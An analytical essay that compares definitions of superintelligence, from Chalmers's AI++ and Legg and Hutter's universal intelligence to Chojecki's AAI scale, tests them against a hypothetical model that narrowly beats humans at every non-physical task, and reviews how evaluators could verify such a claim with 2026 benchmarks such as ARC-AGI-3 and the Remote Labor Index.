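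The mouse is difficult to use as a yardstick because it can't translate at all, so it has no error rate to compare with a person's. The comparison does convey a gap that adding more mice can't close, since a million mice couldn't translate a contract either. If AI++ were that far above people, perhaps no group of experts could match it, however large. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers used the looser phrase "intelligence of far greater than human levels".

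Chalmers also argues that AI++ would follow AI+ within decades, and perhaps within years, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevented it. His reasoning is Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Anyone who accepts it may not care much whether the hypothetical model is already superintelligent. Still, being able to produce a superintelligence soon doesn't make a machine superintelligent, and people might decide not to let it produce one.

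### A gap of twelve standard deviations

The most exact definition comes from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model for forecasting AI progress. It has separate milestones for matching the best experts and for superintelligence. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, must match or exceed the best human experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. For an artificial superintelligence (ASI), the gap between it and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

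The project explains how to measure such a gap for a related milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from whatever process produced today's researchers, as if from parallel Earths. Find the percentile *p* at which the AI's ability falls among them, then convert it into a number of standard deviations above the median, *s* = Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or bell curve. The AI qualifies when

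*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × [*s*(best) − *s*(median)].

The median is zero on this scale, so the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is. If the best researcher is four standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches, the AI has to be twelve above, which fewer than one person in 10³² would reach. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so the hypothetical model could beat every researcher in history and still fall far short of this threshold.

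The project's test for a TED-AI is whether the system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. Remote work consists almost entirely of text, speech and images, so the hypothetical model has the ability, and whether it is a TED-AI depends on how much computing power each copy needs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that "virtually all" has no precise meaning in the project's definitions. The 95% figure makes the term precise for jobs, but not for tasks.

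For ASI, the project adds the doubled gap to the same 95% test. It defines the median professional as the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. Otherwise the standard would depend on how many people enter each profession and how good they are.

Requiring a big margin on virtually all tasks is a problem because many tasks have a best possible result. Suppose the median translator makes ten mistakes in a thousand pages and the best makes one. Even a perfect system would make only one fewer than the best translator, so no system can be far ahead of her in accuracy, however intelligent it is. A large margin is possible only on tasks where the best human falls well short of the best possible result, as is probably the case in research, engineering and strategy. Genewein and colleagues' requirement that an ASI be perhaps ten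 times faster partly avoids this problem, because a system can keep getting faster after it has stopped making mistakes.

### Whether the threshold belongs to the model

Speed makes it hard to say what exactly is superintelligent. In an illustration from *From AGI to ASI*, 20,000 human experts do 200,000 expert-years of work in ten years. If a model only as good as one of those experts ran as 20,000 copies at ten times human speed, the copies would together do the same amount of work in one year.

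Running 200,000 copies at human speed also supplies 200,000 expert-years in a year, but it may not finish the project in that time, because some work has to happen in order. Researchers have to choose an experiment before they can analyse it. Suppose one of the project's ten years consists of such steps and any number of workers can share the other nine. With *N* copies running at *k* times human speed, the project takes (1 + 9 × 20,000/*N*)/*k* years.

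| Copies | Speed compared with a human expert | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | the same | 10 years |
| 200,000 | the same | 1.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | the same | 1.2 years |
| 20,000 | ten times | 1 year |
| 200,000 | ten times | about 10 weeks |

If a project includes a year of steps that must happen in order, copies of a model working at human speed can't finish it in under a year, however many there are. Faster copies can, unless those steps involve waiting for something physical. Extra speed doesn't shorten a drug trial in which doctors must follow patients for twelve months. Genewein and colleagues list real time, along with the time it takes to build things, among the fundamental limits on any artificial superintelligence.

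The arithmetic assumes that an expert-year is worth the same whether it comes from a person or a copy of the model. Copies have some advantages, since they can share memories and exchange information much faster than people can. But human groups benefit from having members who think differently, whereas if one copy overlooks a flaw in the plan, the other 19,999 may overlook it too. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of near-identical models could get the benefit that human groups get from their differences.

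Expert-years also become less productive as a field matures. In the comments on the reading group's post, someone who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first experiments were simple enough for many people to have done. Within a few years, a publishable result required sandwiching flawless sheets together and placing wires on them very precisely. This matters less than it seems, because the human experts in the comparison face the same hard problems as the copies.

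If the arithmetic is roughly right, enough fast copies of a model that only equals a human expert can meet a threshold designed to be far above human experts. Genewein and colleagues say that running more copies doesn't make an individual model more intelligent, but they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level copies would amount to ASI. They also estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. A company that could run 2,000 copies this year might therefore run 20,000 next year and cross the threshold without improving the model.

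That sounds wrong if superintelligence is a property of a model, as the question assumes, but quite natural if it is a property of a whole system, in the way that a company can take on bigger projects after hiring more engineers. It seems best to separate how well the model thinks from how many copies there are and how fast they run, which depend mostly on the computers and money behind it. Chalmers's AI++ and the AI Futures Project's doubled gap set thresholds for the model itself, and the hypothetical model might fall short of both. The threshold in *From AGI to ASI* applies to the system. Using it to deny that the hypothetical model is superintelligent requires assuming that the model's owners run only a few slow copies, which would be an odd way to use the most capable model in the world.

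The answer also depends on the comparison group. If "humans" in the question includes any group of humans on any project, the model automatically meets most of the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, and only the extra speed and the tasks that need a body remain in dispute. The table below leaves out physical work and uses the less generous reading, in which the model narrowly beats the best individual at every text, audio and visual task.

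| Definition of superintelligence | What it requires | One copy at human speed | 20,000 copies at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | better than every skilled individual at most non-physical tasks | yes | yes |
| Bostrom, 2014 | greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | unclear | probably |
| Bostrom, speed form | a human mind's work, much faster | no | arguably |
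| Bostrom, collective form | vastly outperforms every current group | no | probably not, as there are millions of human researchers |
| Bostrom, quality form | thinks much better than a human mind | unclear | unclear |
| Chalmers, AI++ | as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse | no | no |
| AI Futures Project, ASI | twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional | no | no |
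| Keep the Future Human | outperforms collective human expertise | no | perhaps, though its suggested minimum speed is 100 times human |
| Genewein and colleagues, main definition | beats large groups of experts, perhaps in a tenth of the time | no | probably |
| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | a large group of humans can't improve its work | probably not | probably not |
| Genewein and colleagues, concession | expert level across a broad set of tasks | arguably yes | arguably yes |

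## The case that superintelligence must be an agent that acts and learns

Genewein and colleagues and the AI Futures Project set thresholds that require increasingly good results on tasks. Some writers think that results, however good, aren't what makes something intelligent. Some of them define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so a machine that only gives answers has at most part of it. Others define it as the ability to learn things one wasn't prepared for, so a machine that starts with every skill has shown very little intelligence.

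### Achieving goals in every possible environment

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed the view about goals mathematically in *Universal Intelligence*. After reviewing many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they proposed that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number showing how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a few rounds and change the guess. A four-month kettle launch fits this pattern, with incoming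 emails as observations, outgoing messages as actions and sales as the reward.

The agent's score adds up its results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
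- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
- Υ is the resulting score, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

An example with a playground slide shows why a high *V* requires planning. On each turn, the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a larger one. The rewards halve every turn, which keeps the total finite. An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward will rest forever and earn less than a fifth of what it could have earned by climbing.

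The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter defend this with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

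The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it plays one complicated game superbly and fails at nearly everything else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and always picks the action with the highest expected reward, gets the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI, and Legg and Hutter don't say what score below AIXI's would be enough for superintelligence.

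### Why this measure doesn't exclude the hypothetical model

In Legg and Hutter's formula, any rule for choosing outputs counts as an agent. Their examples include a person pushing buttons and an algorithm that prints the digits of √e whatever happens. The algorithm has no goal, but it still counts as an agent and gets a low score. The ordinary sense of the word is much stronger, since it requires an agent to choose actions in pursuit of a goal. The hypothetical model takes in a record of what has happened and returns an output, so it is an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense, and the formula gives it a score.

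That score should be higher than any person's. Every observation and action in the formula is a symbol from a finite list, so a tester could type out any of the environments and ask the model for its next move. If the model can expect at least as much reward as a given person in every environment, and more in some, then every term in its sum is at least as large as the person's, and its total is larger.

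The weights given to the environments are controversial, but this argument works for any of them, because a system that is ahead in every environment scores higher whatever the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to how well something makes decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Oddly, the weights also make the score depend almost entirely on tiny puzzles, since a realistic simulation of a kettle launch, with its shops and journalists, might take millions of bits to describe and would then have practically zero weight. Legg and Hutter admit that measuring program length on a different kind of computer can reverse the ranking of two agents.

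The weights do matter when calculating a score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) note that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", meaning roughly that a computer can keep improving its estimate without ever finishing. This means a practical test isn't easy to build.

"Surpasses humans on every task" has to be a claim about how well the model should be expected to do given the information available, because even a more intelligent player can lose a particular game. Legg and Hutter, who also think of intelligence this way, describe a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Players who say yes get the note, and players who say no lose it. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent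 player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. The hypothetical model would presumably say yes, and so lose to that player on a task that consists entirely of text.

They include goals because they think nobody could observe the intelligence of something without an objective, and that it would have no practical importance. They allow that such a thing might still be intelligent in an abstract sense. In their set-up, the goal comes from outside, through the reward, in the way that a trainer gets a dog to do tricks by handing out treats. The agent that scores best is therefore one that can take up whatever goal someone sets. That describes the kettle company's model well, and it doesn't imply that the model has ambitions of its own.

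Legg and Hutter object to tests that only require predicting how a sequence continues, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". This is a good reason not to call a machine superintelligent just because it has passed many written exams. The objection doesn't count against the hypothetical model, because running a launch for four months is one of the tasks it does better than people.

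### Predicting and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, divide intelligence into prediction and steering in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Prediction is guessing what one will observe before observing it, and steering is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A woman driving to the airport predicts that the light is about to change, and steers by choosing turns that will get her there. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every sort of prediction and steering problem, at least where there is room to do much better than people. That condition leaves out tasks like translation, in which the best human may already be close to perfect.

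The hypothetical model can predict, since forecasting the kettle's first month of sales is a text task. Whether it can steer is less clear, because it only writes the plan and the marketing director has to carry it out. But if a grandmaster whispers moves to a child in a chess tournament, the grandmaster's skill wins the games, even though the child moves the pieces. In the same way, if the company's staff follow the model's plan, the model's skill gets the kettle into the shops. If the hypothetical model falls short of Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, the reason will be that its lead over people is too small.

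### Intelligence and power

The phrase "ability to achieve goals" can confuse intelligence with power. A dull king achieves more of his goals than a brilliant prisoner does. If superintelligence required achieving a great deal in the world, the hypothetical model would become superintelligent when the company gave it a bank account and stop being so when the company closed the account.

Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this mistake by comparing agents in the same environments, with the same actions available to each. A model on a computer with no network connection achieves nothing, but its score stays the same, because the score depends on what the model would do if placed in each environment. Power still affects how dangerous a model is, since the same model can do far more harm with a bank account than without one, and that is a reason to track power separately from intelligence.

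A defender of the agency view can reply that some of the skill in achieving goals has nothing to do with power. Suppose a company asks for a plan to launch a new kettle, unaware that it leaks. An oracle might produce a superb plan, while a good manager would find out about the leak and postpone the launch. Knowing which problem to work on is a large part of what makes people effective, and it seems closer to intelligence than to power.

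This is probably the best argument for requiring agency, but deciding what to do is itself a task. The company could have asked the model what to do next and let it question the engineers. At most, the model lacks a tendency to raise the matter unasked, which is a disposition rather than a capability.

### Learning what nobody prepared it for

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to inferring intelligence from skill. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew or could do at the start), its experience (how much practice it has had) and generalization difficulty (roughly, how far the new tasks differ from anything it practised). By this definition, if two systems have similar priors and experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more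 intelligent.

On Chollet's view, skill is merely the output of intelligence, and a system can get it in other ways. With unlimited priors or experience, engineers can build a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but barely able to generalize. If a model beat everyone at a thousand tasks, Chollet could fairly ask how much practice it had needed. He might also say that training was the process that turned experience into skill, and that engineers ran it before anyone used the finished model.

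However, the hypothetical model surpasses people on *every* text, audio and visual task, including learning an unfamiliar card game or a newly invented language. A model with only stored skills would do badly at these tasks, so the objection that the hypothetical model can't learn contradicts the premise.

A subtler objection is that a model may not retain what it learns. A marketing director who has run one launch applies its lessons to the next, while a model whose weights are fixed after training starts the second launch just as it started the first. But a task may last years, so two launches, or a whole career in marketing, can be a single task. To beat the director over a career, the model has to do at least as well as she does in the twentieth launch, perhaps by consulting notes that the scaffold has kept for it. If no model with fixed weights could do this, then no such model fits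 the description, and a model that does fit it must be able to keep learning in some way.

The remaining objection is about how much preparation each learner needed. Suppose a child who has played five card games and a model that has read about thousands of them both learn a new one, and the model plays slightly better after ten hands. The child could still be more intelligent under Chollet's definition, because she did almost as well with much less preparation. The model could therefore win every learning contest and still be the less efficient learner. This isn't certain, because the definition also takes generalization difficulty into account, and the model must also win contests unlike anything in its training.

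Legg and Hutter have a different intuition about efficiency. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their example concerns computing resources, whereas Chollet is concerned with priors and experience. Like him, they consider learning quickly from data part of intelligence, but their formula doesn't penalize an agent for what its designers built into it. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a position between the two, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that intelligence reduces to it.

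Measuring how efficiently a system learns seems a very good way to predict how it will cope with tasks it wasn't prepared for. Efficiency is less plausible as a requirement for superintelligence, because a machine that learned every new subject better than any human might then not count as superintelligent merely because it had read a lot beforehand.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In the February 2026 paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, propose that researchers aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They measure SAI by how quickly the system learns new skills.

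They divide definitions of advanced AI into those about what a system can *do* and those about what it can *learn* to do, and they have several objections to the first kind. One is that nobody could build a system that performs well on everything, because with finite energy and an infinite number of tasks, the energy available for each task approaches zero. They support this with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no learning method works best on every possible problem.

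Legg and Hutter had already answered an objection based on that theorem. Their formula, unlike the theorem, doesn't treat all problems alike. The energy argument is also weaker than it looks for text, audio and visual tasks, because they have much in common. A system that has learned to read can use that skill in law, medicine and marketing. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but point out that tasks can also interfere with one another. They suspect that a single system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a protein specialist only if it contained something like a specialist. But the hypothetical model, as described, could be a collection of specialists with a good way of choosing between them. Even if the model can't exist, that doesn't tell us whether it would be superintelligent if it did.

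Their second complaint is that a definition based on performance requires testing an ever-growing list of tasks. Speed of adaptation is supposed to be easier to assess. But measuring how quickly a system learns new skills raises much the same sampling problem, because the tester still has to decide which skills to include, and a developer could choose ones that its system happens to learn fast.

Their third complaint is more damaging to the idea of surpassing humans. They argue that people are specialists in what mattered for survival, not general intelligences. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with computers, and it isn't especially hard to write a program that plays much better. We think he is good because we compare him with other people. So human performance may be a low standard even on tasks that humans find very demanding,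 and a model slightly better than the best human at everything might still be far from what is possible. This argument supports requiring a larger margin over humans more than it supports requiring adaptability.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

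Whether the hypothetical model has SAI depends on two clauses of the definition. One covers "any task humans can do", which includes folding laundry, and the model isn't described as being able to learn that. The other covers tasks outside the human range, which are harder to assess because it is easy to surpass people at something they can't do at all. A model that located objects by echo slightly better than chance might beat nearly everyone and still be useless at it. Goldfeder and colleagues require such tasks to have "utility", but admit that they haven't defined it.

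The definition also implies that a system could have SAI while being worse than people at almost everything today. If it needed a week to learn each skill, it might be unable to draft a contract now but be the best drafter in the world a week later. It would be odd to call that system superintelligent and deny the word to one that could already draft the contract and could also learn new skills faster than people.

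### Discovery that doesn't run out

People and societies keep producing new knowledge and technology without any obvious end. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Hughes, Dennis and six colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that a superhuman intelligence must be able to do the same, because by definition it does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.

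Their definition of "open-ended" involves a system that produces a series of things, such as aircraft designs, and an observer who studies them. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the size of the observer's error when she has seen the first *t* designs and tries to predict design number *T*. The system is open-ended for her if its designs have two properties:

- They are novel. For any *t* and any later *T*, there is an even later design *T*′ that she should expect to predict less well, so that on average ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
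- They are learnable. Seeing more designs helps, so that if *t*′ lies between *t* and *T*, then on average ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

A television showing random static fails because it stops being novel once the observer knows that it is random. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new patterns, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because the old patterns don't help the observer predict the next one. The result also depends on the observer. A student of aerospace engineering might learn a lot from designs that would be incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to a superintelligent alien.

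Hughes and colleagues concluded that the foundation models of 2024, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, weren't open-ended. They were trained on a fixed collection of data, so an observer who could model that data would eventually have nothing new to learn from them. But the paper notes that companies retrain their models on new data, so the collection isn't really fixed. It adds that a model also responds to the context someone gives it, and might in principle use that context to keep recombining ideas if something outside the model checked which combinations were good. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a trained model being open-ended as part of a larger system.

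Invention over a long period is also a task. Someone could ask for thirty years of aircraft designs and have engineers judge them, and the hypothetical model would outdo the most inventive engineer alive. Open-endedness in the strict sense requires more than this, because the novelty must never end. No individual meets that standard, since people die, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness over a limited period. A model that eventually runs out of ideas can still beat any individual, though human science as a whole might carry on. So anyone who denies that the model is superintelligent because its ideas might run out is comparing it with all of humanity, and the disagreement is again about the comparison group.

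Making open-endedness a condition of superintelligence also raises a problem. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system would stop being open-ended for human observers if its inventions became so advanced that no human could learn from them. But it would hardly have become less intelligent. They give human observers priority because they want systems that are safe and useful, which is a good reason to want open-endedness but doesn't make it part of what superintelligence means. One could choose a cleverer observer instead, but then people would have no way to check whether the system was open-ended.

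### A scale that requires agency

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, requires a superintelligence to both act and learn. The November paper adapts the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they can use. Chojecki's levels run from AAI-0 (fixed automation) through AAI-4 ("full AGI") to AAI-5 (superintelligence). *Levels of AGI* put autonomy on a separate scale, but Chojecki makes it one of ten scores, each between 0 and 1, that are combined into a single index. To reach AAI-5, a system must meet every requirement below and have an index a fixed distance above the level of a full AGI.

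| Requirement for AAI-5 | What it measures | Does the hypothetical model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coverage | a statistically clear lead over teams of experts in at least 95% of task families | yes against individuals, unclear against teams |
| Sustained self-improvement | whether the system's gains per unit of resources it uses hold up | its description doesn't say |
| Innovation | how often it adds useful new tools and successfully revises itself | no, if it never changes itself |
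| Coordination of at least 0.9 | how much better several copies do than one with the same total resources | its description doesn't say |
| World model of at least 0.9 | whether it gives accurate probabilities for claims that testers can check | probably |
| Embodiment of at least 0.9 | how reliably and safely a robot acts | software may skip this if it meets stricter coordination and world-model scores |
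| Economic throughput of at least 0.9 | good work per dollar | depends on its running costs |

The coverage requirement is less demanding than its name suggests. Chojecki divides the system's average lead by the uncertainty in that average, and suggests requiring a ratio of at least 2. A ratio that high shows that the lead is real, but not that it is large. If the system's lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, it needs an average lead of 0.04 when a family has 25 tasks, but only 0.002 when it has 10,000.

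Agency and self-improvement are the main criteria that exclude the hypothetical model from superintelligence. Chojecki multiplies the ten scores together and takes a root, so a zero on any score that counts makes the whole index zero. One of the ten is self-revision. If the model never modifies itself, it therefore gets zero overall, however far ahead of people it is at everything else.

Chojecki wants to keep a system's strengths from masking a serious weakness, which is reasonable for a company deciding what to delegate. But as a definition of superintelligence, the index gives the wrong result for the most capable systems. Its coordination score measures how much of a single copy's shortfall several copies can make up by working together. A copy that already does every task perfectly has no shortfall, so it scores zero for coordination and zero overall. A slightly worse system whose copies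 did better together could score higher.

Chojecki also offers a theorem that a "baby AGI", at level AAI-3, will reach AAI-5 in a finite time if it improves fast enough. The proof assumes that each score below its threshold keeps rising at or above some fixed rate, and makes a similar assumption about the system's lead over experts. Given those assumptions, the result is unsurprising. The main uncertainty is whether improvement would continue at that rate, which the theorem doesn't address.

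A system could lose its AAI-5 status without losing any ability. If its owner stopped it from modifying itself as a precaution, it would no longer meet the innovation requirement.

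## How anyone could show that a model surpasses humans on every task

So far we have assumed that the hypothetical model surpasses humans on every task. If a company claimed to have built such a model, someone would have to check the claim, and it isn't obvious how.

Aguilera Briones notes that a phrase like "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. A tester has to make these choices before the test, or the company can make them afterwards in its own favour. The tester also has to choose judges for work that has no single right answer, such as a eulogy or a launch plan.

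Whether a model beats a human can depend on the time and resources each one gets. A translator might have a week, a dictionary and the client's phone number. The model might have ten seconds and only the text, or the company might have it write a thousand drafts and then pick the best. A tester could easily get opposite results from these two set-ups, even though neither the translator's ability nor the model's has changed.

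To show that a model beats the best person at each task, a tester has to find that person, which is hard. ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzles for AI systems, compares the systems with about 500 members of the public, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). If ability at a task follows a bell curve, the best of 500 randomly chosen people is about three standard deviations above the average, while the best of eight billion is more than six. Beating everyone in the test group would therefore be weak evidence of beating everyone alive.

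### Three hundred wins in a row

Suppose the tester has settled all this and has a list of 100,000 tasks. She draws 300 at random, and the model wins every one. If the model lost on 1% of the list, its chance of winning 300 random tasks in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore be about 95% confident that it loses on no more than 1% of the tasks, but it could still lose on as many as 1,000.

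After *n* wins out of *n*, the highest loss rate *p* that she can't rule out with 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes it close to 3/*n*. The last two rows of the table also account for their samples covering much of the list.

| Tasks drawn, all won | Losing tasks she can't rule out, among 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 9,500 |
| 300 | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 8 |
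| 95,000 | 0 |

An evaluator with a list of 100,000 tasks who wants at most a 5% chance of missing a single task the model loses has to run 95,000 of them, because that task could be anywhere on the list. A smaller sample can support the claim that the model wins at nearly every task, but showing that it wins at every task requires running practically the whole list. One clear loss is enough to refute the claim that it wins at every task.

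Showing that a model beats humans at even one task also takes many comparisons. If judges prefer the model's translation to the best translator's 60% of the time, a tester needs about 160 comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing that the model is better. Testing 300 tasks this way would take about 48,000.

Judges also make mistakes. If they wrongly favour the human on 5% of tasks, a model that deserved to win all 300 would have about a one in five million chance of doing so. A sensible tester would therefore expect some losses and check whether the model or the judge was at fault in each one.

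### Why there is no list to draw from

Nobody has a list of every text, audio and visual task. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of dividing up what a model can do. The first is to use psychologists' frameworks of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory. These have only about ten to twenty main headings, and Morris and colleagues warn that too few categories can conceal strengths and weaknesses. The second is to use a more detailed database of practical skills, such as the American O*NET, which has 232 work activities, or the European Commission's ESCO, which has about 14,000 skills. They think such a list is either too long to be practical or, if someone shortens it, somewhat arbitrary. The third is to record what people actually use AI for, but this provides little information about tasks that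 people haven't yet tried to give to a model.

Even a list of 14,000 skills isn't a list of tasks, since a single skill like "draft contracts" covers millions of different contracts. The results also depend on how finely the list divides the work. For example, 200 languages make 19,900 pairs, and if each pair were added to the list as a separate skill, translation would make up more than half of the entries and a random sample would mostly test translation.

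*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define anything mathematically, because there is no standard distribution of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into one score and no fixed budget of resources. This seems right about the phrase on its own. But if a tester states her list of tasks, her weights and her budget, her result is meaningful for that list. The company, though, wants to make a claim about every task.

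Genewein and colleagues suggest narrowing "everything" to tasks of current and future human interest. That would sensibly exclude most of the pointless puzzles a computer could generate, but nobody can list the tasks that will interest people in the future.

Testing one task of each kind isn't a reliable substitute for testing a full list, because models aren't equally good at similar tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the observation that a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, and that small changes in wording or formatting can make the difference. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that seemed similar. A model that translates one lease perfectly may therefore still make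 mistakes in the next.

### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

Four tests give a fair idea of how far existing systems are from the hypothetical model. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score of the company's flagship model. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* ranks models on 122 long professional workflows from 55 sub-industries. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of small puzzle games. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) gives the newest results.

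| Test | Best result | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98%, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's own figure) | the model solves every problem |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon | the model passes every workflow |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, depending on the set-up | roughly, the model needs no more actions than the median person who finished each level |
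| Remote Labor Index | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 | the model's work is at least as good as the professional's on every project |

Only the last two tests measure models against people. Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath, and a mathematician would probably solve far fewer of the problems, but the score doesn't show how many. Astra passes only 42.6% of the workflows in Agents' Last Exam. Specialists would probably pass most of the workflows in their own fields, since people do work like this for a living, but Snorkel AI's ranking has no human score to check this.

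People are still clearly better at much of the work that involves images and sound. In the Remote Labor Index, one client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement to match a voice-over, and a third wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The Center for AI Safety says that none of Fable 5's three attempts would pass as finished work. It also says that AI still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

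Existing systems do some visual and audio work well, though. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* notes that the agents tested in 2025 succeeded mostly at work such as sound effects, separating vocals from a recording, logos and advertising images. So within audio, AI could match a professional at isolating the vocals in a song but not at writing down its notes.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a result can depend on test conditions. Players get no instructions, so they must explore each game to learn how it works and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a player takes relative to humans. Counting actions is one way to measure experience, so the test is a practical version of Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficient learning.

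ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, or harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that Astra can keep using its earlier work.

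| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the widely reported comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. Astra itself did much better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one, so much of the apparent gap between the models came from the test conditions.

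OpenAI had complained about this in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, and also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long enough. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its point.

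Which harness is fairer depends on what the tester wants to know. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface. Those are good reasons to use the Standard harness to rank models. For comparing a model with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to fair, because a person playing the games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago and would be handicapped if she had to rely only on notes.

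A test can also give the model too much help. In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own programs, and for one maze game it built separate tools for finding routes, fighting guards and predicting patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

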